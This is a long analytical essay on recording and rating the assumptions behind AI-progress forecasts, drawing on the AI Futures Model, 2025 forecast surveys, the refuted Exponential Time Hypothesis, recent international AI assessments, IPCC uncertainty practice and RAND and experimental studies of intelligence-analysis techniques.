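The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) is one of the best-documented revisions of an AI forecast. The same group produced the scenario *AI 2027*. The model starts from METR's time-horizon trend and a guess at the horizon an AI system would need to replace all the programmers at a leading AI developer. It then adjusts the trend for slower growth in compute and other inputs, for AI's own contribution to research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the last.

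Readers can change the model's parameters on a website and see how the dates change. This is valuable because, as the group says, only some of the values rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, replaced accelerating growth in the time horizon with steady exponential growth. This delayed the projected date of full coding automation by five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months, steady growth gave 2030. A reader who disagrees with Kokotajlo can see how much of the disagreement comes from this assumption.

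The new model projected full coding automation about three to five years later than the model the group published with *AI 2027* in April 2025. The group explained the change using a related milestone, the "superhuman coder", whose projected date moved from January 2027 to December 2031 with the median parameters. About two of these five years came from a lower estimate of AI's effect on research before the milestone. Slower projected growth in compute and staff, the inclusion of compute for experiments, and updated parameters each added roughly a year.

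The group had not realised that its older model assumed software progress would not get harder as researchers used up the easier ideas. It also found a bug that exaggerated how much AI systems would speed up research on the way to the milestone. Nobody knew about either problem, so neither could have had a signpost. The group says that these improvements to the model changed its views more than new data did, so a review should set aside time to look for entries missing from the register, even if no signpost has been triggered.

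Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, moved the median from late 2030, the model's result with his parameters, to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors and possible shortages of training data. He had similarly moved the older model's superhuman-coder date from December 2028 to 2030, and by December 2025 he thought the later date looked more accurate. The size of such an adjustment is a matter of judgment, but stating it separately lets other people remove it or choose their own.

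The group also logged later corrections. On 8 January 2026 it fixed an issue in its comparison of the two models. The fix slightly changed the new model's date for a superhuman coder and slowed its projected progress after that. That month the group also clarified how its forecasts had changed since *AI 2027*. The notes on the corrected comparison give the date and direction of each change but not the old figures, which a full log would include.

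Kokotajlo said in advance that he would shorten his timelines if time horizons kept growing at the current pace or faster, or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, because he believed companies had sped up progress by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, and could not keep expanding it at that rate. The latest doubling time of 3.6 months gives no sign of such a slowdown, so by his test the evidence now favours earlier dates. He could still be right about what caused the faster progress, in which case forecasters who treat the recent pace as permanent would be repeating the Danish traffic forecasters' mistake, this time with a temporary boom.

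### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI, with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, scored a survey in which 421 people had forecast AI progress for 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts underestimated progress on some questions and overestimated it on others.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast |
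|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| Cybench, cybersecurity challenges | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
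| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | Too fast |

The reasons forecasters gave for their predictions suggest which assumptions failed. On Cybench, some had assumed that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores because they would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, some expected scores to climb quickly to about 90%, as they often do on benchmarks once progress starts. A group that recorded only the forecasts would know that both were wrong but not which assumptions to revise.

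The revenue forecast started from an outdated figure and underestimated growth, and the two errors were similar in size. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion, or 1.36 times as much. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4 from the outdated figure, but revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8, which is 1.4 times the forecast factor. Epoch AI puts more weight on the unexpectedly fast growth, but a register that dated every starting value would have made the outdated figure easy to find before anyone submitted a forecast.

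Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, although three related questions are too few to judge anyone's calibration. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no result because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025, and any signpost that depends on one company's rating system could disappear in the same way.

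### When a named premise fails

A recent example from theoretical computer science shows especially clearly why it helps to record which conclusions depend on which assumptions. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. The hypothesis was that for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. A stronger version makes a similar claim about related problems with longer clauses.

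Researchers used both versions as premises, although they could not prove either. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions such as the strong version, but that they were unlikely to be disproved soon. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that the hypothesis is false. The proof gives an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in a time whose main factor is 2 raised to a multiple of n × log log n / √(log n). This exponent grows more slowly than n, so for large enough formulas it falls below cn for any fixed positive c. The strong version implies the original one, so the strong version is false too.

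Two days later, Fortnow listed some of the affected results in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). One is that finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a network of n points takes exponential time. Another, based on the strong version of the hypothesis, is that no algorithm can find two orthogonal vectors in a large collection substantially faster than by comparing every pair. Researchers had stated these results in the form "if the hypothesis is true, then …", so Fortnow could tell they were affected without re-examining the proofs.

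The results have lost their support, but they may still be true, because a false assumption does not make the conclusions drawn from it false. In a register, the right response would be to re-rate them as unsupported and look for another argument, not to mark them as false. Fortnow also identified problems that the new algorithm does not help with, such as the travelling salesman problem. The best methods for it still take roughly 2ⁿ steps, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

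A failed premise can also matter a great deal for one purpose and not at all for another. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is no better than an exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Theorists have lost an assumption that many results depend on, but people who run software to solve such problems can carry on as before. A register's effect column should therefore name the result it refers to.

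AI forecasts rarely depend on their assumptions as clearly as a proof depends on its premises. A proof that omits a necessary premise is invalid, and other mathematicians will probably notice. It is harder to notice when a forecast omits the assumption that a trend will continue, because the forecast still reads well. When an assumption fails, a register can quickly identify the forecasts that relied on it, but someone still has to estimate new probabilities for them.

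### Late signposts and slow reviews

A signpost loses most of its value if someone writes it after seeing the result. An owner who wants to keep A2 could respond to a horizon of 80 hours by deciding that the threshold should have been 75. The CIA's analysts did something similar in 1973, when they kept waiting for one more sign of war. Groups that think of a good signpost late should be free to add it, but they should record the date they added it and use it only to test later results.

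Changes in the measurements can also trigger a signpost by mistake. Another correction as large as METR's in 2026 would lower a horizon of 110 hours to 88, below the threshold of 95, although no AI system had changed. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) calls this problem "benchmark drift" and recommends that forecasters report which version of a benchmark they used, how they linked it to other versions, and where extrapolation begins. The definition of a signpost should include the same details.

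Many review schedules are also too slow for AI. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between annual reviews. Even the AI Futures Project, which works mainly on AI forecasting, took eight months to replace its April 2025 model. At that pace, the horizon would have quadrupled in the meantime. Quarterly reviews would limit growth between reviews to a factor of about 1.7, and a signpost could trigger an extra review.

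But more frequent reviews make it easier to react to noise. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at the recent pace. A group that re-rated A2 after every new model would mostly be responding to measurement error. It could instead review A2 after one surprising result but wait for a second before changing the rating, unless somebody has to make a decision in the meantime.

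## Using a register in a scientific assessment with many authors

A forecasting group of three or four people can re-rate an assumption in an afternoon. An international scientific panel has dozens of members, each an expert in part of the subject, who sign a common text and may never have discussed some of its premises. Four large assessments of AI appeared in 2026, and readers can check more of the reasoning about the future in some than in others.

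### Current practice in four assessments

The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a register. It draws on interviews with nine researchers and gives reasons for and against each of four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. For example, a stall is plausible because larger models may bring smaller gains than developers expect. But it would also require several years with hardly any useful new algorithms, which would be unusual given the record since 2012.

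An annex translates the scenarios into METR's time horizons for software tasks, starting from GPT-5's 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. If progress stalls, the horizon doubles once more and stays there. If it slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and if it accelerates, each takes 10% less time. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% "relatively arbitrary" and work out what other values would do. When the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take

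d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r) months

or simply d × n months if r is 1. The dates in the annex fit a target about 20 doublings away:

| Each doubling takes | Months for 20 doublings | Date in the annex |
|---|---|---|
| The same time as the last | 140 | 2037 |
| 3% less time | 106 | 2034 |
| 10% less time | 61 | 2030 |
| 30% less time | 23 | 2027 |

Changing one guessed percentage can move the date by up to ten years. Readers who disagree with the guess can substitute their own, which few published AI forecasts make so easy.

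However, the same annex has a wording problem that a register could have caught. Hobbs and colleagues stop extrapolating at task lengths of one month, which they set at 43,830 minutes. That is about 730 hours, or every hour of a calendar month, while the working month that Kwa and colleagues used has 167 hours. The two "months" are 2.1 doublings apart, or 15 months of progress at a doubling time of seven months. Anyone who compares the two forecasts without noticing this will think they agree more closely than they do.

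The paper also needs signposts, but no chapter or annex covers them. Its evidence ends in October 2025. In the stall scenario, AI systems in mid-2030 can complete four-hour software tasks, but METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours in February 2026, the month the paper came out. The acceleration scenario implies a horizon of roughly 12 hours for November 2026, when METR's figure was about 40. Dividing that figure by 2.3, the size of error ErnestScribbler considered, still leaves it above the fastest of the four scenarios. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in the meantime. A stall could also still happen, since Hobbs and colleagues allow for rapid progress until 2027 and a plateau afterwards. But somebody should recalculate the numbers, and the register would record who is responsible for doing so.

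Any error in the scenarios could affect other assessments. The OECD says in a note published with *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* that the paper contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues. Over 100 experts worked on that report, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser. If both documents cited the same numbered assumptions, the editors of one would know what to check when the other was corrected.

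The leaders of the International AI Safety Report have found that yearly publication is too slow. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* explains why they began issuing shorter "key updates" between editions. The *Second Key Update* (2025) covered technical safeguards and risk management. A shared register would allow even smaller updates, in which the authors re-rate one premise and list the sentences it affects.

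The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, lists six "critical uncertainties": capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. Each has a five-point scale of possible outcomes, and each of the five scenarios combines them differently. The method dates from 2023, when there were five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, giving 32 combinations. The team discarded the incoherent ones, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative among the remaining 13. This is a good way to choose scenarios for testing a policy, but the vote did not measure how likely the experts thought each scenario was, and the Government Office for Science says likelihoods are outside the report's scope.

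The Government Office for Science also keeps something like a version history, in an annex on changes since the previous edition. According to its account of the method, labour displacement is now separate from adoption because the old category mixed up how widely people use AI with what it does to their jobs. Anyone writing a register should look for compound premises like this, because an expert who accepts only half of one cannot rate it sensibly.

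The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) has 40 authors and covers many more subjects, from farming to children's rights. The panel cites a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of certain software tasks. Its main forecast of capabilities is that "if this rate of improvement continues", AI agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. Going from 12 hours to a 40-hour work week takes seven months at the faster rate and twelve at the slower, and "soon" could describe either. METR's figure reached about a work week four months after the report's publication.

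Elsewhere the panel drops the condition. It describes the field as advancing towards networks of agents and "ultimately, self-improving systems", and it sorts expected developments into short, medium and long term without giving dates. According to a disclaimer, the text represents a broad consensus and members need not endorse every point. That disclaimer is reasonable for 40 people writing about so many subjects, but readers cannot tell how many members doubted the sentence about self-improving systems.

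| | Hobbs and colleagues | Government Office for Science | United Nations panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | A doubling assumption for each scenario, with trends in computing power, data and algorithms | Six critical uncertainties | Conditions within individual sentences |
| Ratings | Reasons for and against, but no probabilities | No likelihoods | Broad consensus on the whole text |
| Link to conclusions | Numbers that a reader can change | Each scenario combines six outcomes | A reader has to work it out |
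| Signposts | No chapter or annex | No chapter or annex | No chapter or annex |

The British and OECD assessments appear to contradict each other. The Government Office for Science's first key finding is that AI capabilities will continue to increase, whereas Hobbs and colleagues, in the OECD assessment, consider a plateau plausible. Part of the disagreement is probably about definitions. The British team counts gains from building existing models into better products, while the OECD's definition of a stall allows for such products even when the leading models have stopped improving. If each assessment's register had separate entries for models and products, officials who use both documents could see whether any disagreement remains.

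Hobbs and colleagues decline to give probabilities because the future of AI is so uncertain, and the nine researchers they interviewed had little confidence in their own predictions. But those researchers did say what they expected for 2030, and their answers matched the slowing and continuing scenarios. Although nine people are too few for a reliable estimate, a minister would have learned more from their individual probabilities, however far apart, than from the statement that all four scenarios are plausible.

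### What climate assessment can lend

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has been writing assessments with many authors for longer than anyone in AI. Under its guidance on uncertainty (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), authors judge whether the evidence for a finding is limited, medium or robust, and whether agreement is low, medium or high. They combine the two judgments into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Where authors can estimate a probability, they use fixed terms such as "likely" for at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. They also write a "traceable account", a passage in the underlying chapter that explains how they arrived at the rating, and the summary for policymakers cites the chapter sections behind its statements.

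AI assessments could adopt nearly all of this. Separating evidence from agreement would be particularly useful, because AI researchers can agree on claims that outsiders can't easily check. One example is the claim that AI is speeding up research inside AI companies, for which much of the best evidence is confidential. However, the fixed terms need numbers printed beside them, because some readers will be used to the IPCC's scale, where "very likely" begins at 90%, and others to the scale used by American intelligence analysts, where it begins at 80%.

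The IPCC also makes its projections conditional on named emission scenarios. In its 2021 report on physical science, the best estimate of warming by 2081–2100, compared with 1850–1900, is 1.4°C in the lowest of five scenarios and 4.4°C in the highest. The "very likely" ranges for these two scenarios, 1.0–1.8°C and 3.3–5.7°C, do not overlap.

Whether scenarios of this kind are informative depends on how much of the total uncertainty they account for. For any forecast quantity X and set of scenarios S,

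variance of X = average variance within scenarios + variance between scenario averages

Suppose the lowest and highest emission scenarios were equally probable and their ranges roughly bell-shaped. The scenario averages are 3°C apart, so the variance between scenarios is 1.5² = 2.25. The average variance within them is about 0.3. The choice of scenario would then account for nearly 90% of the total variance, so knowing future emissions would remove most of the uncertainty about warming.

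Forecasts of AI's economic effects have so far shown the opposite pattern. The United Nations panel cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and experienced forecasters, whose median forecast for AI's annual contribution to American productivity growth was about 1.2% by 2030, and 1.9–2.0% if AI advances rapidly. Nearly all of the disagreement was within the scenarios for AI progress, not between them, so experts who assumed the same rate of progress still disagreed about how it would affect labour markets. An AI assessment that copied the IPCC's format, with one column for each rate of AI progress, would leave most of that disagreement unexplained.

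Climate scientists can also treat emissions largely as an outside input. Governments and companies decide how much to emit, and a climate model calculates the response. In AI, investment depends partly on capabilities, so the input is partly a result of what forecasters want to predict. The IPCC has a good reason not to assign probabilities to its scenarios, because its readers' decisions help determine which one comes true. The Government Office for Science can make the same argument for leaving out British policy. But nobody in government can decide whether larger models stop improving, so that premise should have a probability.

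Climate researchers also have a longer record to test their models against. AI forecasting lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate against, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of methods for predicting when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. The IPCC can take more than five years to complete a full assessment. If AI time horizons kept doubling about every four months, as they do now, they would grow more than 30,000-fold in that time.

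### A procedure for a panel

Sarma and colleagues ask for influential AI forecasts to face the kind of scrutiny that climate and macroeconomic models get. They recommend "red-teaming" of core assumptions, in which people deliberately try to break them, along with transparent sensitivity analyses and regular comparison of predictions with outcomes. A panel with many authors could do this in five steps:

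1. The authors of each forward-looking chapter draft entries for its premises, each with exact wording, evidence, a date and an owner.
2. People outside the panel challenge the draft. They can propose new entries, split compound ones and object to wording that no result could contradict.
3. Every expert rates every premise privately, before seeing anyone else's ratings.
4. The panel publishes the full spread of ratings, with a short statement from anyone who dissents.
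5. Each headline sentence about the future cites the entries it needs.

In the third step, the panel should ask for three probabilities for each premise: that the premise is true, that the headline forecast comes true if the premise is true, and that the forecast comes true if the premise is false. Ten premises require 30 probabilities, which take half an hour at a minute each. Reading the evidence takes far longer, but panel members should be doing that anyway.

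Panel members have to give their ratings privately because they may move towards a famous colleague's number if they hear it first. The panel must also publish the spread, since the average can be a view that nobody holds. In the earlier example, the forecast that METR will report a 400-hour time horizon by mid-2028 has a probability of 0.8 if the four-month doubling time continues and 0.2 if it does not. If half the panel gives continued four-month doubling a 90% chance and the other half gives it 30%, the first half should put the forecast at 74% and the second at 38%. The panel then contains two groups with fairly definite and opposed views, but readers who see only the 56% average could think that every member is unsure.

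The panel could cite assumptions by their labels in the register. Its conditional forecast might then read: "If horizons keep doubling about every four months (A2), AI agents will complete half of week-long software test tasks by the end of 2026. Panel members' probabilities for A2 run from 30% to 90%." This is longer than "AI agents will soon complete tasks that take weeks", but a government department could plan with it. When the owner of A2 changes the entry, a text search for the label finds every sentence that needs to be reviewed.

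Someone also has to connect the entries to decisions. Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers for revising plans that assume slow progress, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or automating more than half of AI research. They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions about policy, such as how the expected date would change under a different level of investment or after a diplomatic agreement. Such questions need their own entries, because a trend line through past results does not show how a treaty would change the trend.

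### Whether a list of premises locates disagreement

People who recommend registers often hope that a list of premises will show opponents exactly where they disagree. The three private probabilities make it possible to check whether it does. Suppose Ana and Ben come from opposite halves of that divided panel and forecast 74% and 38%. They disagree only about the premise, so their forecasts would match if they agreed on it.

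Now suppose both give the premise 70%. Ana thinks the forecast has a 90% chance of coming true if the premise holds and 50% if it doesn't, while Ben says 40% and 10%. Their overall probabilities are 78% and 31%. This gap is larger even though they agree about the listed premise, so their disagreement must come from something else. A panel that collected only ratings of premises would report consensus.

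*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes the best-known attempt to find such dividing points on AI, but the points it identified explained very little of the disagreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposed views on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median probability was 20% among the concerned participants, all of them specialists, and 0.12% among the sceptics, most of whom were "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The two groups worked together to find "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds as much as possible. After weeks of discussion neither side had moved much. One of the best cruxes was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty.

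The result is discouraging, but the participants had to settle a dispute about 2100 by finding questions that would be answered by 2030. The two groups were also much closer on the broader question of whether AI would do severe harm of several kinds, including extinction, at some point in the next thousand years. The median was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Much of the original disagreement was therefore about how soon and how completely things would go wrong. A forecast for 2028 depends on premises that people can check by 2028, so its cruxes might explain more of the disagreement, but nobody has shown that they do.

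Disagreements over definitions are easier to resolve. Sarma and colleagues report a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. Two people quoting the same survey could thus be 69 years apart because they had chosen different events. A register removes this confusion. But Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they use the same definitions. They ask whether such people disagree about facts, theoretical models or values. A panel could ask dissenting members to say which, since more data may settle a dispute about facts but not one about values.

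A list can also uncover disagreement that a shared conclusion hides. For example, Anthropic judged in a risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low. METR reviewed the report in October 2026, and its best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

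On a panel, the two organisations could both have signed the statement "the current risk is low", but their reasons imply different forecasts. If next year's models are much more capable, METR will lose its main reason for reassurance, whereas someone who trusts the safeguards may see no reason to change the risk rating. If members had privately rated the assumptions "the models are not yet capable enough" and "the safeguards work", the panel would have seen this difference in advance. For a panel that must update its conclusions every few months, finding such fragile agreement may be more valuable than explaining open disputes.

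### Length, bargaining, interests and reassurance

Because reports are already long, the register should cover only the few headline sentences about the future, and list only the premises that are both doubtful and important to them. That might mean ten or twelve entries on two pages. The UN's preliminary report has hundreds of references, and a register of all its statements would be unreadable. Most of those statements describe the present and need only ordinary citations. Hobbs and colleagues already use several annexes for material of this kind, so a table at the front of them would save readers time.

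Negotiation is a more serious threat. Government delegations approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, and any group that needs everyone's consent will be tempted to adopt wording that nobody can object to, such as "progress may continue". The UN's AI panel and the independent experts behind the safety report had full discretion over their content, so they are in a better position than the IPCC. They could protect the register further by fixing the wording of each entry before anyone rates it, since delegates would have much less to bargain over once 40 people had submitted their ratings. If members cannot agree on the wording, the panel should print both versions and collect ratings for each.

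If ratings are anonymous, experts cannot be held to account for careless answers. A panel could publish the numbers without names and let dissenters decide whether to sign their statements. It could also keep the named ratings sealed until the forecast's date has passed, then publish them with scores. Some experts might refuse to take part on those terms, but those who agreed would have a good reason to think before answering.

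Interested parties are harder to keep out. The UN panel observes that AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly receive only the test data that developers choose to share. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, but acknowledge that the leading developers are best placed to measure how much of AI research AI now does. Their own report shows how difficult full independence has become, because language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft, although human researchers directed, checked and revised it.

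Excluding AI companies would lose some of the best evidence. A panel can accept their data but mark each item that outsiders have been unable to check, and assign the entry to someone with no stake in it. It should also report company employees' ratings separately. If they put a premise at 90% and academics put it at 50%, readers can decide whether the employees know more or want it to be true. The same rule should apply to campaigners for a slowdown, who may have their own reasons to expect rapid progress.

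The last danger is that a register makes an assessment look more solid than it is. Official reports already attract confident descriptions. In the United Nations announcement of the preliminary report, the special envoy Amandeep Singh Gill described the problems of inequality it documents as "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". The authors were more modest and warned that any snapshot of such a fast-moving field needs a commitment to revision. A table with 40 experts' ratings could easily invite more confident descriptions, even if its assumptions had been listed without being examined, as has happened in American intelligence papers.

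A panel can make this less likely by publishing which wordings, ratings and headlines the procedure changed, if any. The panel should also ask each member for the probability that the forecast fails for a reason missing from the list. Printing the average answer below the table would be useful, even if it were uncomfortably high, such as 25%.

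## Evaluations of the check and related techniques in intelligence work

Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of the key assumptions check, in which some forecasters carry it out, comparable forecasters do not, and researchers score both groups' forecasts against what happens. Without evidence that the check improves forecasts, there is more reason to worry that a table of assumptions merely looks rigorous.

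For a long time, intelligence agencies hardly considered running such trials. At a US National Academies workshop, the Canadian defence psychologist David Mandel described telling a military research board that one could study whether an analytic method works. He said nobody had suggested this to the board's members before.

### RAND's pilot review

A small RAND pilot study is the closest anyone has come to evaluating the check in the agencies' own work. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) interviewed managers, analysts and specialists in method in 2014, and found that none of their agencies routinely measured how structured techniques affected the quality of analysis. They then searched 63 finished papers for signs of such techniques and compared the papers with the standards in Directive 203. The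 sample included work by the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for all the American agencies.

| Papers | Number | With a structured technique | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA intelligence assessments, two weeks in July 2014 | 29 | 6 | Scenarios (3), assumptions check (1), indicators (1), two teams arguing rival cases (1) |
| National Intelligence Council products, July 2014 | 14 | 4 | Scenarios (2), "what if" exercise (1), indicators (1) |
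| Defense Intelligence Agency and CIA papers on four issues, 2013 | 20 | 8 | Scenarios (5), brainstorming (1), indicators (1), historical analogies (1) |

Only one of the 29 CIA assessments was built on an assumptions check. That assessment challenged a widely shared judgment on a high-priority topic. The analysts identified four key assumptions behind the judgment, weighed the evidence for and against each, and noted where information was missing. They also worked out what would follow if an assumption was mistaken, and asked whether it had once been correct but no longer was. In an appendix, they gave their confidence in each assumption, recorded dissenting views, and rated how much the conclusion depended on that assumption. Adding an owner and a review date to each entry would turn such an appendix into an assumption register.

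Artner and colleagues thought the check had helped the analysts discuss a range of plausible outcomes in a volatile situation. They doubted the paper would suit a senior official who wanted a single most likely projection, and expected it to be more useful to officials who already knew the subject well.

In most of the CIA assessments written without a structured technique, analysts predicted a single outcome, that current conditions or trends would continue, and did not state or question the assumptions behind that view. The reviewers still considered many of these assessments incisive and useful.

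Writing assumptions down did not always lead analysts to question them. Many National Intelligence Council papers opened with a list of key assumptions but offered no alternative hypotheses. One Council memo relied on a crucial assumption that the reviewers considered open to challenge, and they thought an explicit check would have improved the memo.

Overall, the papers that used structured techniques covered a broader range of outcomes, and those with an explicit assumptions check distinguished assumptions from judgments most clearly. The reviewers examined how analysts presented their reasoning, not how accurate it was, so the study cannot show whether the four assumptions held or whether the papers with structured techniques were more accurate. A paper with three scenarios will almost always cover more outcomes than a paper with one projection, but an analyst who describes two rival outcomes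 at length and gives each a 50% chance has still not said which is more likely.

The comparison also mixes the effect of a technique with other differences between the papers. All the papers with structured techniques dealt mainly with open-ended future developments, while some of the others dealt with factual questions. Analysts who had time for a check may also have had time to write a better paper. Some papers could be in the wrong group, because a check at the start of a project may not be apparent from the final text. Artner and colleagues considered this unlikely for most of the CIA assessments, since nearly all of them described their research design.

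Artner and colleagues presented the work as a demonstration of how the agencies could evaluate their methods, not as a final judgment on those methods. The agencies did not pay for a larger version.

### Coulthart's survey and review

Stephen Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one American intelligence agency for his dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*. One in three reported never using structured techniques. Use was associated with training (Cramér's V of 0.41, on a scale from 0 to 1) and more weakly with whether analysts thought the techniques valuable (0.23). Coulthart found no statistically significant relation between use and time pressure, although nearly everyone Artner and colleagues interviewed said that many analysts find the techniques too time-consuming. Perhaps analysts cite a lack of time because that is easier than saying they doubt the method.

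Coulthart also reviewed research on 12 core techniques, using a random sample from more than 2,000 studies. He found moderate to strong evidence for three of them: the analysis of competing hypotheses, brainstorming, and devil's advocacy, in which somebody argues against the favoured view. The key assumptions check is not among the three, perhaps only because hardly anyone has studied it.

Some of that support is disputed. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, reject the favourable verdict on the analysis of competing hypotheses that Coulthart repeated in a 2017 article. They object that the earlier studies were small, often lacked suitable control groups and almost never measured accuracy. Artner and colleagues mention experiments in which devil's advocacy did not lead people to re-examine their assumptions and sometimes made them more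 confident in their existing views.

Coulthart's broader findings can help people organise a check. Conflict tended to improve analysis, which is a reason to invite outsiders who doubt the forecast instead of assigning a colleague to pretend to. Face-to-face collaboration reduced creativity, so group members should probably list their premises separately before they meet. Weighing evidence also appeared to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis. An experiment supported the findings on creativity and weighing evidence, but its sample was only 21 graduate students.

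### Experiments with competing hypotheses

The nearest controlled evidence comes from studies of the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Heuer devised and the CIA teaches in the same Primer as the key assumptions check. Both methods require analysts to write down reasoning they usually leave unwritten and to rate it item by item. In the analysis of competing hypotheses, the analyst makes a table with hypotheses as columns and evidence as rows, then rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 to 2. The analyst adds up only the negative ratings and ranks the hypothesis with the total closest to zero as the most likely. If hypothesis A has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and B has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, the method ranks B as more likely, although most of the evidence favours A.

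Mandel and colleagues tested the analysis of competing hypotheses on 50 trainee analysts at a British intelligence organisation. They randomly assigned 25 to take a course on the method and then use it on a problem. The other 25 tackled the same problem however they liked and took the course afterwards. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examines the same analysts' written work, so the two papers describe one experiment.

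The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. They also knew which of these characteristics the man had. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, Bayes' theorem gives the correct answer:

P(tribe | evidence) ∝ share of population × P(characteristic 1 | tribe) × … × P(characteristic 12 | tribe)

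The last column of the table below repeats the calculation as if all four tribes were equally common.

| Tribe | Share of population | Correct probability | Probability if shares are ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% | 36% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% | 16% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% | 33% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% | 15% |

An analyst who combined the 12 characteristics perfectly but ignored the population shares would have chosen Acanda, the least likely tribe. The method gives no guidance on such base rates, and only 3 of the 25 analysts who used it took them into account, compared with 13 of the other 25. The National Research Council's 2011 review had listed among the possible objections that the method gives no weight to how plausible each hypothesis was before the evidence came in.

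Training in the method made little difference to how many analysts chose the correct tribe, Conda. 36% of the trained analysts and 33% of the untrained ones chose it, when guessing would give 25%. The average gap between an analyst's probabilities and the correct ones was 0.26 in the trained group and 0.21 in the untrained group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups did better than random numbers, which would have scored 0.33, but worse than someone who gave every tribe 25%, who would have scored 0.135. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 177% in the trained group and 154% in the untrained group.

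The method's one clear benefit was that the trained analysts were much better at judging which characteristics were informative. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a statistical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the untrained analysts. But trained analysts who were better at this were not noticeably more accurate about the tribes.

The result most relevant to the key assumptions check is that 15 of the 25 trained analysts tested how sensitive their conclusion was to a change in assumptions, while only one untrained analyst did. The trained analysts had been instructed to do this, so the difference mainly shows that more than half of them complied. Still, the trained group examined its assumptions far more often than the untrained group and was no more accurate.

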